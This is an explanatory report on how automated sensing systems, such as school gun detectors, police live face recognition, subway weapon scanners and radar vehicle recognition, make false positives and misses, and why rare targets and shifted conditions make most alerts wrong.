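# Reliability of automated high-stakes sensing: false positives, concealment and trust in machine classifications

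## How a sensing system reaches a verdict and how its errors are counted

Automated sensing uses software to interpret what a camera, radar, scanner or satellite records, and to report that something is present, what it is, or who it is. Police forces search photographs of unknown people against databases of faces. Schools run gun detectors on their security video, and armed forces use similar software to pick out aircraft and vehicles. The stakes are high because people act on the output, sometimes within seconds and sometimes while armed.

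Sensing systems make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alert for something that is not there or a match to the wrong person. A false negative, or miss, occurs when the system fails to report a real target. These errors affect different people. A false positive may send armed officers towards a teenager holding a phone, while a miss may let a gunman walk past the camera.

How often each error happens depends on much more than the software. To see why, we can follow one reading from start to finish in a gun detector that analyzes video from a security camera in a school corridor.

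### From the lens to the response

The camera produces a stream of still frames, and what they capture limits what the system can detect. A handgun at the far end of a corridor may cover only a few pixels. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists small guns, low video quality, changing light and resemblance to other objects among the reasons guns are hard to detect. A gun in a backpack does not appear in the frames. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), a survey of what the state's school systems use, describes video detection as limited to weapons in plain view.

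The next stage is pre-processing, in which software prepares the frames for analysis. Qi, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video*, built a camera that first checks whether anything in the scene is moving, to avoid false detections in static scenes. If it finds movement, it runs the gun detector on a smaller copy of the picture. Shrinking the picture saves computing time but discards some of the pixels that made up the gun.

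The detector is a neural network, a program whose internal settings engineers adjust to fit thousands of labelled examples. It outputs a box around any region that resembles a gun, together with a score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means a closer resemblance to the guns in the training pictures, but the score is not necessarily the probability that a gun is present. Training also has to include objects that are not guns. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, assembled 14,336 images for their weapon detector. They kept the pictures of phones, wallets, banknotes and cards in the set without labels, so that any detection on them counted as an error during training.

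The system then applies a threshold, the score above which it raises an alert. Dumitru and Spînu discard every detection below 0.7 and also require a detection to persist over several frames. *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2017) describes an early alarm that needed detections in five successive frames. In Qi and colleagues' system, the camera tracks the object and repeatedly runs a small gun/non-gun classifier on it. After more than three "gun" results, it sends a cropped picture to a server, where a larger classifier checks it again. They deliberately made the first stage permissive because the later stages could discard its false detections but could not recover a gun it had missed.

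An alert should then go to a person. No system in the Maryland Center for School Safety survey identifies weapons with complete accuracy, and the agency concludes that every alert needs human verification. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff validate or cancel each alert, and validated alerts go to the police. The police response is the final step, and the responding officer may know nothing about the pixels, score or threshold behind the alert.

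### Something, what, and who

The gun camera does two tasks at once. Detection finds an object of interest in some part of the picture, and classification determines what kind of object it is, such as a pistol rather than a phone. Engineers choose how fine the classes should be. Dumitru and Spînu chose a single class, "weapon", that covers firearms, blades and blunt objects, because they reasoned that a guard needs to know that a weapon is present more than what type it is. Identification, which establishes who is holding the object, is a separate task that needs separate software. ZeroEyes, which sells gun detection, says in *Human-Verified Threat Detection* that its product recognises visible threat objects and does not identify people.

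If the school does want a name, face recognition can supply one in two ways. In a one-to-one comparison, someone claims an identity, for instance by presenting a badge at the door, and the software compares the live face with the photograph on file for that badge. In a one-to-many search, no one has claimed an identity, and the software compares a face from the corridor video with every face in a database.

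A search offers many more chances for error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms, sets out the arithmetic in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. Let FMR be the false match rate, the chance that a comparison of two different people scores above the threshold, and let N be the number of people in the database. A search for someone who is not in the database comes back clean only if all N comparisons stay below the threshold, so the chance of at least one false match is:

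FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is, for small values, close to N × FMR, where N is the number of faces in the database and FMR is the false match rate of a single comparison. With an FMR of one in a million, a badge check wrongly accepts an impostor once in a million attempts. At the same FMR, a database search produces a false match about 0.1% of the time with 1,000 faces, 9.5% with 100,000 and 63% with a million. NIST notes that a significant minority of search algorithms work differently, and that some of them hold the false positive rate steady as the database grows.

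A search system can therefore look more accurate in a small test than it would be on a large database. Dumitru and Spînu enrolled 96 people, searched for 4,069 others who were not enrolled, and got no false matches. That is a good result for a building with 96 authorised staff. But zero errors in 4,069 searches is statistically compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about 0.07%. If errors grow with the database according to the formula, that rate at 96 faces would mean a false match in more than half of all searches of a database of 100,000. The test gives no sign that the true rate is that high, but it cannot rule it out.

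Some searches have no threshold. NIST (2021) calls a search with a threshold above zero "identification" and one with the threshold set to zero "investigation". An investigative search returns a candidate list of the most similar faces in ranked order, however weak the resemblance. If the person in the video is not in the database, someone else still appears at the top of the list, which is one reason to interpret similarity scores carefully.

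### Counting the errors

Suppose the gun camera is tested on 1,000 short clips, each showing a person holding something. The object is a gun in 100 clips and a phone, an umbrella or a water bottle in the other 900. The numbers are invented.

| | Gun present | No gun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 (hits) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
| No alert | 10 (misses) | 855 (correct rejections) | 865 |
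| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless clips that set off an alert (45 / 900, or 5%). The miss rate is the share of guns that the system failed to report (10 / 100, or 10%). The hit rate, which engineers often call recall, is the share of guns that it did report (90 / 100, or 90%). The positive predictive value, which engineers call precision, is the share of alerts that are correct (90 / 135, or about 67%).

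People use "false alarm rate" loosely for either the 5% of harmless clips that cause an alert or the 33% of alerts that turn out to be wrong. A guard who has just received an alert needs the second figure, though the rate printed in a brochure may well be the first. Plain accuracy, the share of all clips classified correctly, is even less helpful. It is 94.5% here, but a broken detector that never raised an alert would score 90%.

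The false positive rate and the miss rate each use only one column of the table, so they do not change if the test contains more or fewer guns. The positive predictive value uses a row, which includes both columns, so it depends on the base rate, the share of everything scanned that is a target. The base rate is 10% in this invented test. It would be far lower in a real corridor, where a far smaller share of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

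Dumitru and Spînu report a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 90.2% for their weapon detector on 2,191 test images. Only 444 of those images had no weapon, so about four in five contained one. The recall might carry over to a corridor with similar images, but the precision can't, because far fewer of the corridor's images would contain a weapon. *AI-Based Weapon Detection for Security Surveillance*, a review of 101 research papers from 2016 to 2025, gives a range of 78% to 99.5% for precision and 83% to 97% for recall. Unless the papers used the same test images, a higher precision in one than in another may reflect an easier mix of images.

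If a paper reports recall, precision and the number of test images in each group, a reader can calculate the false positive rate even when the paper omits it. Qi and colleagues tested their server-side classifier on 998 pictures of guns and 980 of other things, and report a recall of 99.69% and a precision of 95.99%. This implies roughly 40 false positives, or about 4% of the non-gun pictures. The researchers attribute these errors to some very hard cases and call the problem unsolved.

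### Moving the threshold

No threshold can eliminate both kinds of error, because the scores of harmless clips and gun clips overlap. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology, represents the two sets of scores as bell curves. Most harmless clips score low, but a few score high because some umbrellas look very like rifles. The curve for gun clips lies further to the right, at higher scores, with a tail of low scores from guns that are small, blurred or half covered. The threshold is a vertical line through the two curves. Harmless clips to the right of the line are false positives, and gun clips to the left of it are misses. Moving the line right removes false positives but adds misses, and moving it left does the reverse.

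The distance between the centres of the curves, in units of their standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), has the name d′, pronounced "d-prime". If both curves are normal and equally wide, one hit rate and one false positive rate are enough to calculate it:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the invented test, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.93. With the separation fixed at that value, the same detector gives these results on the same 1,000 clips at different thresholds:

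| Threshold | Guns reported | Guns missed | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 90 | 51% |
| Original | 90 | 10 | 45 | 67% |
| High | 73 | 27 | 9 | 89% |

The detector itself is the same in every row. A buyer told only that false positives fell by four fifths would not know that the system now misses 27 guns instead of 10.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one point for each threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. As *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* explains, the curve always runs from the bottom left corner, where the system never raises an alert, to the top right, where it always does. A better detector has a curve that bows closer to the top left. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, but moving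 to a higher curve requires better evidence or a better model.

The distinction helps diagnose a drop in performance. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) argues this for people who watch for rare events, and it applies equally to cameras. A falling hit rate could mean that the curves have moved closer together, in which case false positives should rise, or that somebody has raised the threshold, in which case false positives should fall too. Nobody can tell which happened from a log of hits alone, or from a log in which false positives were close to zero from the start.

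d′ has a weakness of its own, because it assumes equally wide curves. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 airport screeners inspect simulated bag images, sometimes under normal instructions and sometimes under instructions to flag bags more readily. The change of instruction should have shifted only the threshold, yet d′ fell. A likely explanation is that some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others, which makes the target curve wider than the harmless one. An alternative measure, d_a, stayed constant. It includes the ratio s between the spread of the harmless curve and that of the target curve:

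d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false positive rate)]

The screeners' data fitted an s of about 0.5 to 0.6. Guns on video also vary in difficulty, so the corridor camera may well have a similar s. With an s of 0.6 and the same starting point, the high threshold would catch 81 guns instead of 73. A single pair of published error rates is therefore not enough to predict how a detector will perform after a customer changes the threshold.

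Dumitru and Spînu give a measured example from the fire and smoke detector in the same system as their weapon detector. On 4,306 still images, extra filters for confidence, size and colour cut the false positive rate from 19.4% to 8.9%, but also cut the hit rate from 89.7% to 53.6%. On the equal-width assumption, d′ dropped from about 2.1 to 1.4, and simply raising the threshold would have reached the same 8.9% while still catching about 78% of the fires. On video, the full chain cut false alarms from 13 of 25 harmless clips to 1 and still caught 23 of 24 fires. It included a requirement that a detection persist over several frames, which gives the system more evidence, whereas raising a threshold does not. With only 25 harmless clips, though, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 20%.

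### Where each kind of failure enters

Failures can arise at different stages of the sensing process. When guns are rare, even a system working as designed can produce far more false alerts than real ones, because a small false positive rate applies to a huge number of harmless scenes. Unfamiliar conditions affect the detector, whose training pictures may not include a particular corridor's lighting or camera angle, and a threshold chosen for the old scores may no longer suit the new ones. Concealment affects the signal earlier, by keeping the gun out of view or changing how it looks, although some computed patterns target the detector directly. Poor data also starts at the sensor, and pre-processing can make it worse. The cause of a miss is not always obvious from outside. In EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022*, a school district's own trial of a commercial gun detector,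 one camera produced no detections. The tester found this understandable for a distant rifle, but not for a weapon that an officer drew and held up closer to the camera. When the software passes a score to a person, that person may misread 0.9 as a 90% chance that a gun is present. Misplaced trust affects the human check, where a reviewer may approve every alert or, after enough false alarms, dismiss a real gun.

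## Why most alarms are false when the target is rare

In the invented test of 1,000 clips, where one clip in ten showed a gun, two out of three of the gun detector's alerts were correct. Suppose the same detector monitors real corridors, where one scene in 100,000 contains a gun. It still reports 90% of the guns and raises an alert on 5% of harmless scenes. Over ten million scenes, it would report 90 of the 100 guns and raise about 500,000 false alerts, so only about one alert in 5,600 would be correct.

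### The calculation

Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the share of alerts that are correct. Let p be the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false positive rate. Of everything scanned, a share p × h consists of targets that set off an alert, and a share (1 − p) × f consists of harmless things that set one off. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

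PPV = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Take a live face recognition camera, which compares passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. A million people walk past, 100 of them are on the list, and the system detects 90% of those. The result then depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
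| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 10 | 90% |

A vendor could truthfully say that the system in the top row lets 99.9% of innocent people pass without an alert, yet eleven of every twelve alerts would be wrong. According to IT Brief Australia, the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia gave an example with the same false-alarm rate, in which 100,000 people passing through a transport hub would trigger 100 false alarms. If one in 10,000 of those people were on a watchlist, the system would also produce about nine correct alerts.

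The same rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after an alert = odds before the alert × (h / f)

The likelihood ratio of an alert, h / f, is how many times more probable an alert is for a target than for a non-target. Before any alert, the odds that a passer-by is on the list are about 1 to 10,000. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is 900, and an alert raises the odds to 0.09 to 1, a probability of about 8%. With a rate of 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 9,000 and the odds rise to 0.9 to 1, or about 47%. An alert can therefore be strong evidence and still probably be wrong, because so few passers-by are on the list.

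When the hit rate is already high, lowering the false positive rate can improve the odds that an alert is correct far more than raising the hit rate further. Raising the hit rate from 90% to 100% increases the likelihood ratio by only a ninth, whereas cutting the false positive rate tenfold multiplies it by ten. As a rule of thumb for rare targets, most alerts are correct only if the false positive rate is smaller than the base rate times the hit rate.

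### Live face recognition in crowds

Western Australia's police ran a five-month trial of live face recognition that ended on 31 October 2026. Cameras on or near marked vehicles compared passers-by with a list of around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. The police force's page, *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, gives final totals of 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts, 9 incorrect alerts and 122 arrests.

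The force puts the error rate at 0.00065% by dividing the 9 wrong alerts by all the faces scanned. Dividing by the 292 alerts instead gives about 3%. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, cites interim figures of 8 wrong alerts among 209, from more than 905,000 faces. That is 0.0009% of faces and about 4% of alerts.

On either count, nearly all the alerts were correct, mainly because the false positive rate was low. Nine false alerts in 1.38 million faces is about 1 in 153,000, roughly a fifteenth of the 1 in 10,000 rate that produced more false alerts than true ones in the worked example. Targets were also more common than in the example, with one correct alert for roughly every 4,900 faces.

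London's Metropolitan Police reports an even lower rate. Its latest annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025, and the force has not published a 2026 edition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Its press release for the report, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), counts 10 people falsely flagged among more than three million faces, or 0.0003%. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counts 2,077 alerts, so about 0.5% of the alerts were wrong.

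The force's early results were far worse. Big Brother Watch, a UK group that campaigns against face recognition, counted 150 false matches among the 175 that the Metropolitan Police obtained between 2016 and May 2023, or about 85%. The 2017 Notting Hill Carnival deployment alone produced 95 of the 150, and the group's table lists only 3 false alerts and 16 true ones from 2022 onwards. South West Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% of the total in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure is weak evidence because Big Brother Watch's table lists only eight alerts for that year, all from one February day at Oxford Circus.

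With that caution, the odds form suggests that the improvement came mainly from a lower rate of false alerts. At Oxford Circus the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one true one, or about one false alert for every 1,200 faces. In the 2024–25 figures there was one for every 300,000, so the rate fell by a factor of about 250. True alerts became only about six times more frequent, rising from one in 8,600 faces to about one in 1,450.

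Most alerts can be wrong even when the false positive rate is low. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations between February and July 2026. The system raised only one alert, which was false, even though its false positive rate was lower than Western Australia's. Either almost nobody on the watchlist walked past the cameras, or the system missed those who did.

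The Western Australian trial probably showed a smaller version of the same effect. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, about one for every 15,000 faces. Elsewhere in the trial, they raised one for every 4,200. If the false positive rate at the show matched the trial's average, one or two of the 15 alerts would have been wrong, or about 10% rather than 3%.

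### Which rate answers which question

Disputes over these figures are often about which number to divide by. In the Western Australian case, different people need different answers:

| Who needs to know | Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passer-by who is not on the list | How likely is a mistaken alert about me? | False alerts / faces scanned | 0.00065% |
| An officer who has just received an alert | How likely is it to be wrong? | False alerts / all alerts | 3% |
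| The public | How many people were wrongly flagged? | Count of false alerts | 9 |
| A commander looking for wanted people | How many of those who walk past will the system report? | Correct alerts / all passes by people on the list | Unknown |

Big Brother Watch objects that the per-face rate lets police overstate accuracy. In its example, a deployment that scanned 100,000 people and raised 17 false alerts and no true ones could still report an error rate of 0.017%. The railway trial came close to that case. But the per-face rate is the right measure of a passer-by's risk of a false alert, and the per-alert rate has the weakness of changing with the number of wanted people who happen to pass. Police forces could avoid much of this dispute by publishing both rates with the raw counts.

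Overall accuracy is as unhelpful here as it was in the gun test. Essex Police had 61 alerts in 383,356 scans, and one was a false match. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) presents this as 99.9997% accuracy. If the 60 correct alerts identified every wanted person in those crowds, a system that never issued an alert would have been 99.98% accurate.

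Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia proposes a different measure in Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). He argues that the error rate will be known only when the 122 people arrested have gone to court, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. This conflates two kinds of error, because a court may acquit someone whom the camera identified correctly. Conviction rates help show whether the arrests were worthwhile, but not whether the software matched the right face.

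Every rate also depends on how police decide that an alert was correct. For a deployment in Manchester city centre on 12 December 2025, Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists 13 confirmed true alerts, 2 unconfirmed true alerts and a false alert rate of zero. If both unconfirmed alerts were wrong, 13% of that day's alerts would have been false. Big Brother Watch says its observers in London saw people trigger alerts whom officers did not stop, and that police there sometimes recorded these matches as true without further checks.

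### Why misses stay unknown

The Manchester register does not record misses, and police could not count them from ordinary operations, because when the software fails to recognise a wanted person, it deletes that face along with all the others that did not match. Testers can count misses only if they know who walked past.

They can do this by planting volunteers in the crowd. In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used video of 401 volunteers who walked repeatedly past police cameras during five deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The volunteers were agency actors and extras, and young police cadets. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge at every walk, logging nearly 4,000 passes. The laboratory ran the video through Corsight's software with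 a watchlist that combined the volunteers' photographs with about 180,000 police custody images. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised the volunteers on 89% of their passes. The laboratory then removed the volunteers' photographs from the list and ran the video again, so that any match to a volunteer had to be false.

A UK government factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), gives the same 89% detection rate for the algorithm that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. If that rate applied in Western Australia, where there were 283 correct alerts, the system would have missed people on the list about 35 times.

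The real number of misses is probably higher. The volunteers' reference photographs were custody-style portraits taken on the same day as the walks, and the testers had asked them not to look down at their phones near the camera. A wanted person may have a much older photograph on file and a reason to hide. Even among cooperative volunteers, detection varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. At a detection rate of 60%, Western Australia's correct alerts would imply nearly 190 misses, with no change in the published totals.

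### Walk-through weapon scanners

Weapon scanners at entrances have a far higher false positive rate than these face recognition systems. People walk through without emptying their pockets while sensors detect metal objects and software flags any that it classifies as weapons. In the summer of 2024, New York City tried scanners from the US company Evolv in its subway. The police department reported 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns in 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days.

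About 4.3% of scans therefore ended in a false alarm, more than 6,000 times Western Australia's rate per face. At that rate, scanning a million riders would produce about 43,000 false alarms. Even if every knife counts as a correct alert, 91% of the alerts were wrong, and none of them found a gun. This doesn't show whether the scanners missed any guns, since nobody knows whether any rider carried one. Measuring the miss rate would require testers to carry weapons past the scanners, much as the volunteers walked past the face recognition cameras.

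In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive advertising, took action against Evolv over claims that its scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. The settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims about detection and let some school customers cancel their contracts. According to the commission's complaint, a student got a seven-inch knife past a school's scanner in 2022 and stabbed another student. When officials then raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%.

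### Choosing a threshold by cost

The school had reason to accept more false alarms after the stabbing, because searching a bag costs much less than missing a knife. Decision theory makes this reasoning exact. Let C_F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, and suppose that a particular reading has a probability q of coming from a real target. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_F, and silence has an expected cost of q × C_M. The alert is the better choice when:

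q > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, an alert is worth raising whenever the chance of a real target is above about 1%. An operator who accepts dozens of false alarms for each real target may therefore be acting reasonably.

In odds form, the same condition is that the system should raise an alert when the likelihood ratio of the reading exceeds a threshold of (C_F / C_M) × (1 − p) / p. This threshold falls as misses become worse relative to false alarms, and rises as targets become rarer. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the reading should be at least 100 times as probable for a target as for anyone else.

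The National Physical Laboratory's results allow a worked example. The table applies its rates for an 18,000-image watchlist to the earlier crowd of a million people, 100 of them on the list:

| Threshold | Wanted people detected | False alerts | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 86.7% | 50 | 63% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 175 | 34% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 530 | 15% |
| 45 | 93.8% | 1,200 | 7% |

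Lowering the threshold from 60 to 55 finds 2.6 more people but adds 125 false alerts, or about 48 for each extra person found. The next step, to 50, adds about 150 false alerts per extra person, and the step to 45 adds more than 300. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, 55 is the best of the four settings, even though two thirds of its alerts are wrong. The best setting is 60 if a miss is 10 times as bad, and 45 if it is 1,000 times as bad.

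Police can also reduce false alerts by shortening the watchlist, and they would lose few detections if they removed only people who are unlikely to pass the camera. The laboratory expects false alerts to fall in proportion to the number of images, so at a threshold of 55 a list of 1,800 would produce about 18 false alerts instead of 175. If the shorter list still contained the same 100 people in the crowd, 84% of alerts would be correct.

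National guidance in England and Wales allows a much higher false positive rate than recent deployments have had. The College of Policing, which sets standards for the police there, suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. At that rate, Western Australia's trial would have produced about 1,380 false alerts alongside its 283 correct ones. A small trial can meet this target without showing that the true rate is far below it. The Home Office scanned about 7,500 faces at the port of Holyhead in 2025 with no false alerts, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 2,500.

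An average false alert rate can also hide a group for whom the threshold is too low. At a threshold of 50 with 18,000 images, the National Physical Laboratory expects one false alert in 1,900 passes overall, but about one in 375 for Black women. At 55, there were only seven false alerts, from three volunteers, which is too few to compare groups. In the Metropolitan Police's street results, eight of 10 false alerts involved Black people. In the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the force calls the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, but a sample that small cannot rule out a real disparity either.

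The consequences of errors differ from one use to another. Corsight's president, Rob Watts, says the Mall of America, which has 40 million visitors a year, wants alerts only for very certain matches, while police hunting an armed murderer would want to look at weaker ones. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the mall's guards would deal with 4,000 false alerts a year, about eleven a day. Each would take up their time, and the guards might learn to ignore later alerts.

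### When a low false alert rate is enough

The case for live face recognition in policing is strongest where false alerts are rare and quick to resolve. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests in the year it had 10 false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned 470,000 people with one false alert. In Western Australia, Commissioner Col Blanch said each of the nine wrong alerts led to a conversation and none to an arrest. On these figures, an officer can sensibly treat an alert as a good reason to look again and ask a question.

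The argument weakens if officers treat the alert as proof. South West Londoner describes a man named Thompson whom London officers held for 30 minutes and threatened with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. A false match can lead to a short conversation or a half-hour detention on the street, depending on what the officers do next. A match threshold that is suitable when officers only talk briefly to the person may be too low when they detain them.

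The formula does not account for privacy. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calculates that the number of faces scanned in the trial equalled about 45% of the state's population, though anyone who passed the cameras twice would count twice. It argues that a system can work well and still be disproportionate. Changing the threshold does not address that objection, because the cameras scan every passer-by at any setting.

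## Conditions the system was not trained on

Calculations for rare targets use a fixed hit rate and false positive rate. Both rates come from a test, and they hold only while the images a system processes in use resemble the test images. A gun detector trained on bright indoor video may miss many more guns in a dim stairwell, even with the same software and threshold. Distribution shift is the engineering term for a mismatch between the training data and the data a system processes in use.

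### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as a radar image, and y its true class, such as "tank" or "truck". The training data follow a joint probability distribution P_train(x, y), which gives the frequency of every combination of image and class. Distribution shift means that the data in use follow a different one:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

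P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) describes which images occur, and P(y) describes the mix of classes. P(y | x) is the probability of a class given the image, and P(x | y) is the range of appearances within a class.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, snow turns the images white, but the correct label for a tank is still "tank". A model that had learned P(y | x) for every possible image would still give correct probabilities. Real models learn it only for images like their training examples, and their outputs on other images are unchecked extrapolations.

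In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same, as when a gun detector moves from test images of which half show guns to a corridor where one image in 10,000 does. The hit rate and false positive rate survive the move, but a score that engineers had matched to real probabilities needs a correction:

odds in use = odds in the test × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in the test)

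In the test, where half the cases were positive, a score of 0.9 meant odds of 9 to 1 that a case was positive. In the corridor, where 1 case in 10,000 is positive, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. Label shift is the easiest kind of shift to correct, because anyone who knows the new base rate can recalculate the probability with simple arithmetic.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of label y given input x. If a school's drill team starts to practise with replica rifles, a rifle shape in the corridor is less likely to be a real weapon than it was when engineers labelled the training pictures. A sharper camera may not help, and somebody has to supply new labels.

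All three definitions assume a fixed list of classes. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) therefore treat inputs whose true class is not on the list, such as a vehicle type absent from the training data, as a separate case. Shifts also vary in degree. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) call cloud or noise over familiar scenes a near shift and a distinctly different sensor or region a far shift.

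### Background and angle in place of the object

Training adjusts a network to use whatever separates the classes in the training pictures. If the background or the camera angle separates them more easily than the object does, the network will rely on that instead. Such a cue is called a shortcut feature, and it can go unnoticed for years if the test pictures contain it too.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes, by day or night and in any weather. For more than 25 years researchers have compared recognition methods on MSTAR, a public set of SAR images showing ten military vehicles, and recent networks identify about 99% of them correctly. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained and tested a network on these images with a blank square covering the vehicle, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground around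 the edge of each 128-by-128-pixel image. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

The ground in the MSTAR benchmark's pictures evidently differs from vehicle to vehicle, and the training and test pictures share those differences. Details of the collection that might explain this are not public. Researchers first reported the problem in 2004, and *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) concludes that the benchmark normally hides it.

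A newer benchmark did not remove the shortcut. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in several scenes, at several angles and in two radar bands. With the vehicles blanked out, Shaya's network was right 63.3% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. Shaya then trained a network on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it in factory, urban and woodland scenes:

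| What the network sees | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Hiding the background in the new scenes raised accuracy by 8 points, so the background was misleading. But moving to the new scenes had lowered accuracy by 74 points, so the background explains only part of the loss. Some of the rest may still come from the ground, because the "vehicle only" square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle only about 45, which left some ground visible. The vehicle's own radar signature probably also changes with its surroundings.

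Viewing angle matters about as much. A radar's depression angle is how steeply it points down at the ground. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) notes that a steeper angle shortens the shadows vehicles cast in the image. Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied the angles. Accuracy averaged 57% when the test angle was 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over two or three angles did not help, because each angle then had fewer examples.

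Older results look better, but they come from tests in which the methods had to distinguish three vehicles rather than forty. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, reports that methods trained at a depression angle of 17° had an average accuracy of 98.15% at 30° and 76.32% at 45°.

In another experiment, Shaya gave the network training images at the test angle for 30 of the 40 vehicle types and withheld them for the other ten. At a 45° gap, accuracy on those ten was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. The network misidentified 89.5% of the pictures of those ten as one of the 30 types it had seen at the test angle, because it had learned to use the angle itself as a cue. A user who saw 69% accuracy on the 30 types would have had little reason to suspect that the network failed on the others. Shaya's paper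 is a single-author preprint that relies mostly on one network design, although three repeated runs agreed closely.

### The Air Force test and Project Maven

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recogniser that performed poorly on images from a new angle. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a report in Defense One, the program first worked on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile obliquely. When given data from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence in its answers was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

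The 90% in the anecdote was never a measured success rate. The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it cannot show which change caused the drop in performance. Without the number of images or classes, it is impossible to judge how poor a result 25% was. Still, under controlled conditions, Shaya later measured a large drop after a big change of angle.

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The figures here cover only its image recognition, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes from the targeting platform that displays the results. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarizes tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time and analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. Air Force Times,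 citing the same Bloomberg report, adds that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither account gives the analysts' rate in those conditions, so part of the drop may come from images in which people could not identify the objects either.

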